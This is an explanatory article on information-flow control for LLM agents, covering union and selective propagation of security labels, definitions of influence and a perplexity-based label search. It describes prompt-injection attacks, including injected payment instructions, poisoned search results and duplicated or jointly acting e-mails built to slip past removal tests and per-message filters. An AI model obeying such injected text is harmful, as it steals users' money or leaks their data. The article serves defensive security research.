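# Propagating security labels in LLM agents only from the inputs that influenced the output

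## Security labels in LLM agents and why they spread too far

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling outside functions, known as tools, to do things like search the web, read a mailbox or transfer money. Some of the data these tools return comes from strangers, and some is confidential. Information-flow control, used in computer security for decades, is one way to handle this mixture. Every piece of data carries a label that records how far to trust it and who may see it. The labels travel with the data, and a fixed program checks them before the agent acts.

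Security labels are hard to propagate through a language model because the model processes its whole input at once, and nothing in its code records which parts of the input a given output came from. The cautious approach is to give the output the strictest label found anywhere in the input, but this soon blocks harmless actions. Since 2024, several research groups have tried a more permissive rule that propagates labels only from the inputs that influenced the output.

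### Agents and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the simple loop that most agents run. A program keeps a conversation history, called the model's context, that begins with the developer's system message and the user's request. It sends this history to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either text for the user or a request for a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The program, not the model, runs the call, appends the result to the history and sends the longer history back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

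An LLM agent receives instructions and data in the same text, so anyone who controls some of the data can try to insert instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a payment app. An attacker, Mallory, writes a command into the description field of a transaction. When the user later asks the agent something that requires the list of recent transactions, the tool returns the list, including Mallory's text, and the model sends her 100 dollars. Mallory needs only ordinary customer access to the app, and the tool works as designed. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can also observe the effects of some tool calls, so an injection may aim to leak confidential data as well as steal money.

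Developers train models to ignore such text and put filters around the models. Costa and colleagues object that these defences are probabilistic, so they give no firm assurance. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. Information-flow control is one of the mechanisms it recommends.

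### Labels, lattice, join and sink

In the simplest useful scheme a label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is either public or private. That makes four labels, which run from permissive at the bottom to restrictive at the top:

```
               (untrusted, private)
                ↗              ↖
 (untrusted, public)      (trusted, private)
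                ↖              ↗
                (trusted, public)
```

Information may flow only in the direction of the arrows. The two labels in the middle are unordered because each is stricter than the other in one respect. The set is a lattice, which for present purposes means that any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. The join is the most permissive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

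Suppose that a user tells a banking assistant, "Pay this month's rent." The context also holds the user's standing-order record, with the landlord's account number and the amount, 900 euros, which the application loaded from the bank's own database when the session began. And it holds a web page about repairs, left over from an earlier question about a dripping tap. The request is (trusted, public), the record (trusted, private) and the page (untrusted, public). A text that draws on the request and the record gets the label

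$$(\text{trusted}, \text{public}) \sqcup (\text{trusted}, \text{private}) = (\text{trusted}, \text{private}),$$

and a text that draws on the record and the page gets

$$(\text{trusted}, \text{private}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{private}).$$

The second result is stricter than either input because the join takes the worse value in each part separately. Finer lattices work the same way. Costa and colleagues also use sets of permitted readers as confidentiality labels, and the join is the intersection of those sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both.

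The research assumes that the initial labels are already supplied and correct. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, point to existing sources of labels, such as mail servers that mark outside mail as external and office suites that classify documents. A single tool result may need several labels, one per field, so labels are best attached to regions, which are stretches of the context with one label each. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled regions the most restrictive label, whereas Zhong and colleagues assume they are public and trusted. A forgotten label therefore makes the first design less convenient and the second less safe.

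Labels take effect only when data reaches a sink, an action or output channel that a policy guards. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential tool call may proceed only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and a call that sends data out may proceed only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Zhong and colleagues express this as a single check. Their policy assigns each tool call $t$ a maximum label $P(t)$, and a call with label $\ell$ proceeds if $\ell \sqsubseteq P(t)$, where ⊑ means "at most as restrictive as". When a check fails, Costa and colleagues' planning loop aborts, while Zhong and colleagues' system asks the user.

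If the policy for the rent payment requires trusted arguments for the tool send_money but allows private ones, since the bank already knows the account number, then $P(\text{send\_money})$ is (trusted, private). The comparison doesn't use a language model, so injected text can't persuade a model to approve the call. Security therefore depends on whether the call carries the right label.

### The union rule

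Costa and colleagues state the conservative rule, union propagation, as part of the basic planner from which they develop FIDES, their complete system. Whenever a message $m$ arrives, the planner appends it to the history $h$ and raises the label of the history:

$$\ell_h \leftarrow \ell_h \sqcup \ell(m).$$

When the model answers, its response gets the join of $\ell_h$ and the label of the tool descriptions. The descriptions sit at the bottom of the lattice, so the response simply gets $\ell_h$. If the response is a tool call, the call and every one of its arguments inherit that label. For an output $y$ and a context $C$ made of regions $c$, this comes to

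$$\ell_{\text{union}}(y) = \bigsqcup_{c \in C} \ell(c).$$

In the rent example, the join of the labels on the request, record and page is (untrusted, private). This is not ⊑ (trusted, private), so the check stops the payment. Yet both arguments, the account number and the 900 euros, were copied from the trusted record, and the page about dripping taps did not influence them.

Why not simply leave the page out of the sum? In ordinary software a tracker could. After the line `total = price + tax`, the variable `total` depends on `price` and `tax` and, as far as that line goes, on nothing else, and the tracker can see this in the code. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, offers no such line to inspect. It computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and moves information between tokens by attention. In the account of Xu, Li and colleagues (2026),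 in *Sightline*, an attention head at position $t$ compares a query vector $q_t$ with the key vectors $k_i$ of all positions up to $t$ and takes a weighted average of their value vectors $v_i$:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \bar{o}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token receives some positive weight, however small. The remaining operations work on each position separately, which leaves attention as the only route from one token to another, and that route is open from every earlier token to every later one. Some models do restrict certain layers to a window of recent tokens, but information can still travel from window to window through the stack of layers. A tracker that followed these connections as it follows assignments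 in code would conclude that the output depends on the whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly treats label propagation through LLMs as an open problem, with the union of the input labels as the only assumption available at present.

An input can be in the prompt without affecting the output. Xu and colleagues examined LLM calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the values that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request. These were single calls in which a developer had chosen each input for a purpose. An agent's history also accumulates material from earlier steps that is no longer needed, so the share of inputs with no effect may well be higher there.

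*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) more directly measures over-tainting, where an output gets a stricter label than its real dependencies call for. It compares FIDES with a new tracker called NeuroTaint. FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of 140 control scenarios in which nothing propagated from source to sink. NeuroTaint's own developers ran the comparison. Constructed scenarios are weak evidence of how often over-tainting happens in daily use, but these do show it happening on a large scale.

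### Label creep

One blocked payment would be a nuisance. But under union propagation the label of the context can only rise, and it stays up for the rest of the session. The literature calls this label creep, a term for which Siddiqui and colleagues cite Sabelfeld and Myers's *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), a survey written long before anyone built an LLM agent. Suppose that the bank customer's policy also demands trusted input for calendar entries and e-mails, and leaves tools that only read unguarded:

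| Step | Event | Label of the context | Check at the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application loads the standing-order record | (trusted, private) | none |
| 2 | The agent fetches the page about repairs | (untrusted, private) | none |
| 3 | The user asks for the rent payment; the agent proposes send_money | (untrusted, private) | fails |
| 4 | The agent reads the user's calendar | (untrusted, private) | none |
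| 5 | The agent proposes a reminder for next month's rent | (untrusted, private) | fails |
| 6 | The agent proposes to e-mail a receipt to the user's flatmate | (untrusted, private) | fails |

If the system asks for confirmation at step 3 and the user agrees, that call goes through but no labels change. No check fails at step 4, but the untrusted label spreads further. A tool result's label is the join of its source's label and the label of the call that fetched it, because an attacker who steered the call could have chosen what to fetch. The calendar's contents therefore enter the history as untrusted, although the calendar is a trusted source, and they would keep that label even if the program then deleted the web page.

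Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread in multi-agent systems. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, distributed them over five agents, marked one call per task as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced the high label or ran under it. In networks where agents had to pass data through intermediaries, this share was higher than it would have been with direct links, and the gap grew with task length. In further runs, the share fell when they added agents or concentrated the sensitive tools in a few agents. But the high label kept spreading even in the ideal network, where any two agents that needed to exchange data had a direct link, and they concluded that system design alone cannot fully prevent this. The simulation contains no language model and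 assumes the conservative join from the start, so it measures the rule's effect in theory and not on real workloads.

In a system that asks the user instead of aborting, label creep produces many confirmation prompts. Zhong and colleagues warn that users tire of these and begin to approve them without thought. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The post also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic published the figures to justify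 replacing prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if each needless prompt weakens attention to the next.

Over-tainting can reduce security as well as convenience. Suppose the page about repairs in the rent example also claims that the landlord's account has changed, and gives a new number. If the agent puts that number into send_money, the check should fail. It does, but with the same label, (untrusted, private), as when the page was harmless. A prompt that reports only the failed check looks the same in both cases, so a user who has rightly approved it many times has no reason to stop at this one.

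### Passing on only the labels that matter

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed to propagate only the labels of the inputs that were influential in generating the output. Write $I(y) \subseteq C$ for the set of regions judged to have influenced $y$. Selective propagation then sets

$$\ell_{\text{sel}}(y) = \bigsqcup_{c \in I(y)} \ell(c).$$

Since $I(y)$ is a subset of $C$, the resulting label is never stricter than the union label. For the original rent payment, $I(y)$ contains the request and the record, so the label is (trusted, private) and the agent sends the money without a prompt. If the agent takes the account number from the web page, $I(y)$ also contains the page, so the label becomes (untrusted, private) and the check fails, as it should. Users see fewer prompts, and those that appear are more likely to deserve attention.

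All of this assumes that a program can find $I(y)$. A procedure that does so is called an influence estimator, and the model's structure does not automatically provide one, for the reasons given above. If the estimator includes a region that did not influence the output, the output is over-tainted, at worst as badly as under the union rule. If it misses a region that did, the output is under-tainted, meaning that its label is more permissive than its real dependencies justify, and a payment to the account number on the web page passes the check as trusted. Zhong and colleagues maintain that their system avoids under-tainting because it hides every region that the chosen label does not admit before the model produces its output.

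## What it means for an input to influence an output

Selective propagation needs the set $I(y)$ of inputs that influenced an output $y$. "Influenced" can be defined in several ways, which can lead to different labels for the same output. Suppose an agent pays the rent to the right account while its context contains a stranger's e-mail that mentions the same account number. The number in the payment matches the one in the e-mail, but the agent would have paid the same account without the e-mail. Whether the e-mail belongs in $I(y)$ depends on the designer's definition of influence.

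### Four notions

*Content reuse* means that material from a region $c$ reappears in $y$, word for word or paraphrased. *Ghost in the Agent* counts content as reused when a fragment of the source is present in a tool call's arguments or can be recovered from their meaning. In one of its scenarios, a web page contains a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note and include it in a research memo. The memo repeats no exact phrase from the note but still gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment.

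*Control influence* means that a region helps decide which action the agent takes, but none of the region's text appears in that action. Suppose the bank's record lists the landlord's previous account next to the current one, and an untrusted e-mail claims that the previous account is in use again. If the agent acts on this claim, it pays the old account, and every character of the call comes from the trusted record. Clean examples like this are harder to construct than they seem. *Ghost in the Agent* illustrates control influence with a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to an outside server. The paper describes such attacks as leaving no data footprint, but the server's address appears in both the search result and the call, so comparing the two texts would expose the link.

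*Counterfactual necessity* holds if the output would have been different without the region. Models choose their words partly at random, so strictly the comparison is between probabilities:

$$p(y \mid C \setminus \{c\}) \ll p(y \mid C),$$

where $p(y \mid C)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ from the context $C$. *CausalArmor* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, calls the corresponding test leave-one-out ablation and recommends it as a direct measure of the causal effect of removing a span of text. *Ghost in the Agent* builds a similar test into its formal definition of control influence: replacing the region with neutral text must change the call. Some inputs decide an action and still fail this test, as the cases below show.

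*Replaceability* is the notion behind the propagator of Siddiqui and colleagues. Take the regions that a label $L$ admits,

$$C_{|L} = \{c \in C : \ell(c) \sqsubseteq L\},$$

and let $U(y, C)$ measure how good an output $y$ is for the context $C$ (they derive it from the output's likelihood). The output may take the label $L$ if

$$U(y, C) - U(y, C_{|L}) \le \lambda$$

for some small tolerance $\lambda$. Everything outside $C_{|L}$ is then replaceable. This differs from necessity in two ways. All the regions that $L$ does not admit disappear together, instead of one at a time, and small changes don't count. If the page about repairs leads the agent to write "October rent" rather than "Rent October" in the payment's reference line, the page was necessary for that exact output, but it was also replaceable.

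### Explicit and implicit flows

Security researchers drew a similar line for ordinary programs long before anyone built LLM agents. An explicit flow passes data directly, as in the assignment `p := s`, the example in *Towards a Flow- and Path-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis* (2017). An implicit flow arises when a value decides which code runs. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, divide implicit flows further, using a program much like this one:

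```
padded = "xx" + passwd
gotIt  = false
if (padded == "xxtopSecret")
    gotIt = true
send(gotIt)
```

The first line is an explicit flow from the password. If the password is "topSecret", the program sets `gotIt` to true, and anyone who receives that value learns the password. This is an observable implicit flow, because the branch ran. If the password is "abc", the program skips the branch and sends false, which reveals that the password is not "topSecret". Staicu and colleagues call this a hidden implicit flow, since the information leaks through a branch that did not run.

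Content reuse corresponds to an explicit flow, and control influence corresponds to an implicit flow. The match is imperfect because a program uses separate instructions to copy a value and to choose a branch, whereas a language model chooses every token it writes, including each digit of an account number it copies. For models, the distinction therefore depends more on the traces an input leaves in the output than on the mechanism.

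Many practical trackers ignore implicit flows. Staicu and colleagues studied what this misses in 56 JavaScript programs, each with at least one known security problem. Tracking explicit flows alone detected most of the problems. For some privacy-related programs that ran in the browser, detection also required tracking observable implicit flows. Only five programs contained hidden implicit flows, and tracking them revealed no further problems. Tracking implicit flows increased label creep by over 40%. The researchers chose the programs for close study and do not claim that the sample is representative.

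This result probably does not carry over to agents. *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) explains that explicit flows appeal to attackers because they can be exploited parametrically, so one attack works whatever the value. An implicit flow in an honest program usually gives attackers much less, because the programmer fixed what each branch does. But when an agent obeys injected text, the attacker writes the branches. The instruction "If the balance is over 10,000 euros, open this page, otherwise that one" creates an implicit flow that the attacker designed, and one e-mail can contain that instruction and twenty more like it. Staicu and colleagues note that their browser programs, unlike the rest of the sample, may be malicious.

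### One run and all possible runs

All four notions concern a single run, with one context and the output that the model produced from it. Noninterference covers every context that could have been there instead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define it for a small programming language in which agents can prompt models and run the code that comes back. Simplified to contexts, their definition starts from an observer who sees only material labelled $n$ or lower. Two contexts are indistinguishable to this observer, $C \sim_n C'$, if they differ only in material that the observer can't see. Let $p_n(\cdot \mid C)$ be the distribution of the results as this observer sees them. Noninterference then requires

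$$C \sim_n C' \;\Rightarrow\; p_n(\cdot \mid C) = p_n(\cdot \mid C').$$

With $n$ set to trusted, an attacker can rewrite every untrusted region at will without changing anything the system labels trusted. Garby and colleagues' theorem is slightly weaker because it allows hidden inputs to affect whether a program finishes. The distance between the two distributions is then at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

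Union propagation satisfies the requirement because it labels every output from a context with untrusted text as untrusted. Selective propagation generally doesn't satisfy it. In the rent example, the payment is trusted when the page about repairs is harmless and untrusted when the agent takes a false account number from the page. An observer who sees only trusted results sees a payment in the first case and nothing in the second, so the page has interfered.

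*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves a connection between information-flow analysis and causality. In causal terms, removing a region of the input is one experiment. If the output changes by more than chance, the experiment demonstrates interference, but an unchanged output doesn't rule interference out, because some other replacement might still have changed it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method analyses one specific context, whereas static analysis reasons about all possible executions.

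Even for the single run, an input can play a part when changing it leaves the result unchanged. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a chain in which a retrieved value affects the final decision both directly and through a later step, with equal weight. The later step normally copies the value, but in one run in ten it inverts it. In those runs the two paths cancel, so changing the retrieved value does not change the outcome. With the later step held fixed, the same change has an effect of 0.25. Mahale therefore does not treat a zero effect alone as evidence that a step was inert.

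Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive for agents because it would in effect forbid calling any tool that may write public data after a call that may have read secrets. They settle for explicit secrecy, which requires that secrets not alter what an observer sees for a given sequence of steps, but allows them to alter which sequence the agent follows. An observer of the tool calls can therefore still infer a limited amount about the secrets from the agent's choices.

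### Rent payments that separate the notions

The table shows whether send_money would be labeled untrusted under each notion of influence in five variants of the rent example. Necessity is tested by leaving out one region at a time, and replaceability by leaving out all untrusted regions together. Noninterference has no column because it would give "untrusted" in every row, since the agent read untrusted text and different text could have led to a different call.

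| Untrusted material in the context | Content reuse | Control influence | Necessity | Replaceability | Verdict needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail claims that the old account in the bank's record is in use again; agent pays it | trusted | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | block |
| E-mail repeats the correct account number | untrusted | trusted | trusted | trusted | allow |
| Two e-mails give the same false number; agent pays it | untrusted | trusted | trusted | untrusted | block |
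| Inbox contains no letter waiving the rent | trusted | untrusted | trusted | trusted | usually allow |
| Two e-mails redirect the payment, but only together | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | block |

The e-mail with the correct number is a case of overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough. Without the e-mail, the agent takes the number from the bank's record, and without the record, it can take it from the e-mail. Neither source is necessary, so a necessity test leaves both out of $I(y)$. This doesn't harm integrity here, since the trusted record supports the payment, but it can make the confidentiality label wrong. If the e-mail is private, then every source of the number is private, yet the test labels the number public. Replaceability gives the correct label, (trusted, private), because the record still supplies the number when all untrusted text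 is removed, but nothing supplies it when all private text is removed.

An attacker can deliberately create overdetermination by sending the same false number in two e-mails. Whichever one the tester removes, the other still directs the money to the attacker, so the test counts neither as an influence. Researchers who assign credit among cooperating agents know this weakness well. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents with the same perfect answer, worth 14 points whether one, two or all three supply it. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero credit.

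Overdetermination also means that $I(y)$ may not be a single set. Siddiqui and colleagues built test questions to cover this case. One asks for two people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Document A contains both items for the first person. For the second person, B and C contain one item each, and D contains both. Either $\{A, B, C\}$ or $\{A, D\}$ is enough to answer the question, so there are two correct labels, and the application has to choose between them. Removing the documents one at a time would identify only A, which can't answer the question alone.

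The opposite situation is a joint effect, where inputs change the output only in combination. Suppose one e-mail announces that October payments go to the "collection account" and another lists a number under that name. Together they redirect the rent, but neither would alone. Content reuse identifies only the e-mail with the number, and control influence only the announcement. Necessity identifies both, because the rent would still go to the landlord if either were missing. A filter that examines each e-mail separately could easily pass both.

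*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, distinguishes joint effects from overdetermination by giving the model each of two inputs alone. If both answers match the answer from the combined input, either input was enough. If neither matches, the answer needed both. If the attacker sends both the announcement and the number twice, however, removing any one e-mail doesn't change the payment, and no e-mail redirects it alone. Testing e-mails individually, by removing each one or by giving it alone, therefore doesn't identify those responsible. Removing all the untrusted text at once still exposes the attack.

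The hardest case is an input that influences the output because of what it doesn't contain. Suppose a user says, "Pay the rent unless the landlord has written to waive it." The agent reads the inbox, which is untrusted because it contains outside mail, finds no such letter and pays. The payment call contains nothing from the inbox, and the agent would also have paid if the inbox had been empty. But the payment still depended on the inbox, because a waiver letter would have stopped it. This is a hidden implicit flow whose condition is written in plain English.

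Here the result of a removal test depends on what replaces the inbox search result. If the tester deletes the result, the agent may stop and report that it couldn't check, which looks like influence. *Ghost in the Agent* suggests a placeholder such as "No relevant information found", but the agent had already learned that from the inbox, so its output doesn't change. Only replacing the result with a forged waiver would reveal the dependence. Mahale avoids removal because removal puts the system in a state outside its normal operation, and instead redraws a step from the choices the same agent might have made.

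Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. In their example, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if the customer's balance is not high. When the balance is high, that assignment never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret, and an e-mail that depends on it goes out. A monitor that follows only the executed steps can't label an assignment that never runs.

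For integrity, the policy should usually allow the payment when there is no waiver. The user asked for the decision to depend on the inbox, and the account number and amount come from the trusted record. An attacker who can only send mail can't cause this payment. They could prevent it with a forged waiver, and no check would fail, because a check at a sink only examines calls that the agent makes. The policy should not allow the payment so readily if the attacker can also delete or withhold mail, because the attacker may then be why there is no waiver.

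For confidentiality, the absence of a message can reveal as much as the text of one. Suppose the user says, "Send my flatmate the usual rent reminder unless my employer has given me notice." The reminder contains nothing from the user's private mail, but a flatmate who knows about the instruction learns from the reminder that the user still has a job. The reminder therefore needs the private label.

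### When a trusted source repeats an untrusted one

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that overdetermination lets a trusted source endorse untrusted information by quoting or repeating it. In their example, an untrusted website is at first the only source for a command that answers a user's question, so the agent's answer is untrusted. Then a university's IT administrator confirms the command. Trusted text now supports the same answer, so the propagator labels the answer trusted.

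They are right if the administrator checked the command and the policy allows the agent to rely on what administrators write. The agent could have given the same answer from the administrator's text alone, so the website adds no risk. The e-mail that repeats the landlord's correct number is harmless for the same reason.

But people also repeat things they do not endorse. An administrator who writes, "Several of you have asked about this command; do not run it," has quoted the command too. A text comparison can't distinguish this warning from a recommendation. A replaceability test might, because a model given only the warning should be less likely to recommend the command, though this depends on how well the model interprets the warning.

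Endorsement by repetition fails when the trusted source copied the untrusted one. Suppose a bank clerk updates the standing-order record from a forged e-mail. The record and the e-mail now agree because both numbers come from the forger, so removing the e-mail doesn't change the output. Siddiqui and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that input labels are correct, which means the record should have been labeled untrusted when the clerk copied the number into it. In practice, a label often reflects only the channel through which a text arrived. When an employee forwards an outside message, its contents arrive from an internal sender, and an agent that saves a summary of a web page may later read it back as its own trusted note. An influence estimator uses only the current context, so it can't detect that two sources share an origin.

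Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit operation in the program. In their example, an agent takes a category from an untrusted e-mail, forces it into a fixed list of $n$ tags, and uses the result to tag its reply. The sender can influence the choice of tag, which carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, but can't insert any text. A reviewer can find the operation in the code and decide whether it is justified, whereas no line of code records the decision when an estimator treats agreement between two texts as endorsement. Explicit endorsement would suit the waiver case because the inbox decides only a yes-or-no question. Costa and colleagues handle such cases by adding a data type to the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data but refuse free text.

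### Different notions for integrity and confidentiality

An integrity policy should stop actions that an attacker brought about. Replaceability suits this purpose best, provided that the test removes all untrusted regions together and counts an output as equally good only if it calls the same tool with the same consequential arguments. If trusted inputs alone lead to the same payment, the attacker has gained nothing from the untrusted text. Other text could have led to a different payment, but this matters less because that payment would have faced its own check. Content reuse is too weak for integrity. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (2008) tracks only explicit flows into trusted objects and acknowledges that an untrusted value can still affect their contents implicitly. In an agent, the e-mail about the landlord's old account has this kind of implicit effect.

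Confidentiality depends on what an observer can infer. An observer who knows how the agent behaves can compare the output with what other secrets would have produced. This comparison involves runs that never took place, so noninterference is the right notion of influence here. The flatmate's reminder would be the same without the private mail, but it still reveals something, so replaceability in one run does not justify a public label. The safe options are to keep the union rule for confidentiality or to use only public inputs both to produce the output and to decide whether to send it.

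The trust and confidentiality parts of a label can follow different rules. Garby and colleagues rely on the same separation when they prove that endorsing untrusted data leaves their confidentiality guarantee intact. In the original rent example, replaceability makes the payment trusted and the union rule keeps it private, which the policy for send_money allows. The stricter rule for confidentiality is a drawback only when data goes to people who aren't allowed to read everything in the context, for example if the agent e-mailed a receipt to the flatmate.

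## Testing whether the output survives the removal of restricted inputs

A program can test for replaceability without generating a new output. It removes every input region that a more permissive label doesn't admit, then measures how much probability the model still assigns to the original output. Siddiqui and colleagues posted this method in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

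### λ-similar labels

The method separates the prompt $x$, which is never removed, from the context $C$, a set of labeled documents. In the rent example, the prompt is the user's request, and the context is the standing-order record and the page about repairs. Let $L$ be the union label of $C$, and let $L'$ be a more permissive label. The subcontext $C_{|L'}$ again contains only the documents that $L'$ admits.

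To measure how well a context supports an output $y$, Siddiqui and colleagues use perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/|y|}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the output, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and 2 if it gave each token a probability of one half. The utility $U$ is the negative perplexity, so a higher utility means a more probable output. The replaceability condition then limits the rise in perplexity, and Siddiqui and colleagues call a label $L'$ that meets it λ-similar to $L$:

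$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda.$$

The operator chooses the tolerance λ. For each label it tests, the program gives the model the reduced prompt followed by the original output and reads the probability of every output token. This takes one pass through the model, but it works with a hosted model only if the company hosting it makes those probabilities available.

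Suppose for simplicity that the call to send_money has four tokens and that the second is the account number. Let λ be 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents.

| Context | Token probabilities | Perplexity | Rise | λ-similar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and page | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 1.13 | | |
| Page removed; the record also gives the number | 0.85, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.055 | yes |
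| Page removed; only the page gave the number | 0.9, 0.01, 0.9, 0.95 | 3.38 | 2.247 | no |

In the second row, removing the page makes the call slightly less probable, but the record still supports it, so the label improves to (trusted, private). In the last row, the agent took a false account number from the page. Without the page, the model is very unlikely to write that number, so the payment stays untrusted.

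### The search through the lattice

Trying every subset of the documents would take too long, so the program tests only the subsets that correspond to a label. It considers the labels that it can form by joining the labels of documents in the context. That set is finite even if the lattice is not, for example when labels contain timestamps. The search goes as follows:

1. Start at $L$, the label of the full context.
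2. For each label directly below the current one, form the subcontext and compute the perplexity of $y$.
3. If the rise is at most λ, move down to that label and repeat step 2 from there. If it is larger, abandon that branch.
4. If no label directly below the current one passes, return the current label.

Every comparison is with the full context, so small losses can't accumulate over several steps.

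In the rent example, the search starts at (untrusted, private), which has two labels directly below it. The first, (untrusted, public), admits the page but not the record, and it fails because the page doesn't give the landlord's account number. The second, (trusted, private), admits the record and passes. The label below that, (trusted, public), admits neither document and fails. The search therefore returns (trusted, private), which the policy for send_money allows. When several labels pass and none is stricter than another, the search returns all of them and the application picks one. The complete system then has the model write a new answer from the admitted documents alone, and the system's safety claim depends on this step.

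### Proposition 1 and monotonicity

Siddiqui and colleagues' Proposition 1 has two parts. The search always terminates and returns a minimal set of λ-similar labels, meaning that no label in the set is stricter than another. And if utility is monotonic in the context, the search finds all the minimal labels. Monotonicity means that adding documents never makes the output less probable:

$$C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; U(p(y \mid x, C)) \le U(p(y \mid x, C')).$$

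When a label fails, the search can abandon the branch below it. Every lower label admits a subset of the documents that were already insufficient, so under monotonicity it would fail too.

Language models aren't monotonic, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, and irrelevant text often makes their answers worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on training a language model, found that irrelevant documents reduced scores on factual questions by 30–40% compared with providing no documents. Training on examples with irrelevant context cut the loss to 10%. In *NanoKnow* (2026), even with the right document present, the accuracy of the small model nanochat fell from 0.447 to 0.378 as the number of distracting documents rose from one to four. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors also mislead models trained to reason at length, and that accuracy falls further the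 more a distractor resembles the question.

Account numbers may be especially vulnerable. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested retrieval of a number among 50 distractors. One decoy with the same wording as the correct sentence but a different number reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two reduced it to 33%. Distractors that gave the number another name, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy.

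Most of these experiments measured whether new answers were correct, whereas monotonicity concerns the probability of a fixed output. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) comes closer, since it examines how irrelevant text lowers a model's support for the correct token. It identifies attention heads whose attention to that text coincides with weaker support for that token.

When monotonicity fails, the search can miss a permissive label. Suppose a public document gives an account number, an internal memo gives a nearly identical one, and a secret note explains that the memo is out of date. Removing only the note leaves two conflicting numbers and no way to choose between them, so the perplexity jumps and the search stops at "secret". It never tests the public document alone, which would have been enough, so the output is over-tainted. With only two labels the search has a single step, so this can't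 happen.

The first part of the proposition also seems to need monotonicity. Suppose four documents, numbered 1 to 4, each have their own label, and write 123 for the join of the first three labels. If 123 passes but 12, 13 and 23 all fail, the search returns 123. But if 124, 14 and 1 pass, the search also reaches 1 through 124 and 14 and returns it, although 123 is stricter than 1. The application can discard the redundant label with one comparison, so the flaw does little harm in practice.

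### Cost

With two labels, the test takes one pass through the model beyond the original generation, not counting regeneration. With $k$ labels in a single order from permissive to restrictive, it takes at most $k - 1$ passes. More generally, the number of labels limits the number of passes, as long as the program records which labels it has tested. The published pseudocode omits this record for simplicity and may test the same label repeatedly.

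In the worst case, the number of labels to search grows exponentially with the number of documents. If each of $n$ documents has its own label and every combination has a different join, there are $2^n$ labels, or 16,384 for 14 documents. Lattices built from sets of permitted readers can approach this number when every document has a different audience. Searches usually visit far fewer labels, because branches fail early or the context contains only a few distinct labels.

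Siddiqui and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation in each pass. If the labels form a single order, the program can put the most restricted documents at the end of the prompt. Removing them then leaves the beginning unchanged, so the model can reuse its stored computation for that part. The program can also stop scoring an output early, once its perplexity would be too high for the label to pass even if every remaining token had a probability of 1.

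An application that knows in advance which label it needs can skip the search and retrieve only the documents allowed under that label. The search is useful when nobody yet knows how the output will be used. Siddiqui and colleagues give as examples a cached answer that may later be shown to other users and an e-mail that someone may forward.

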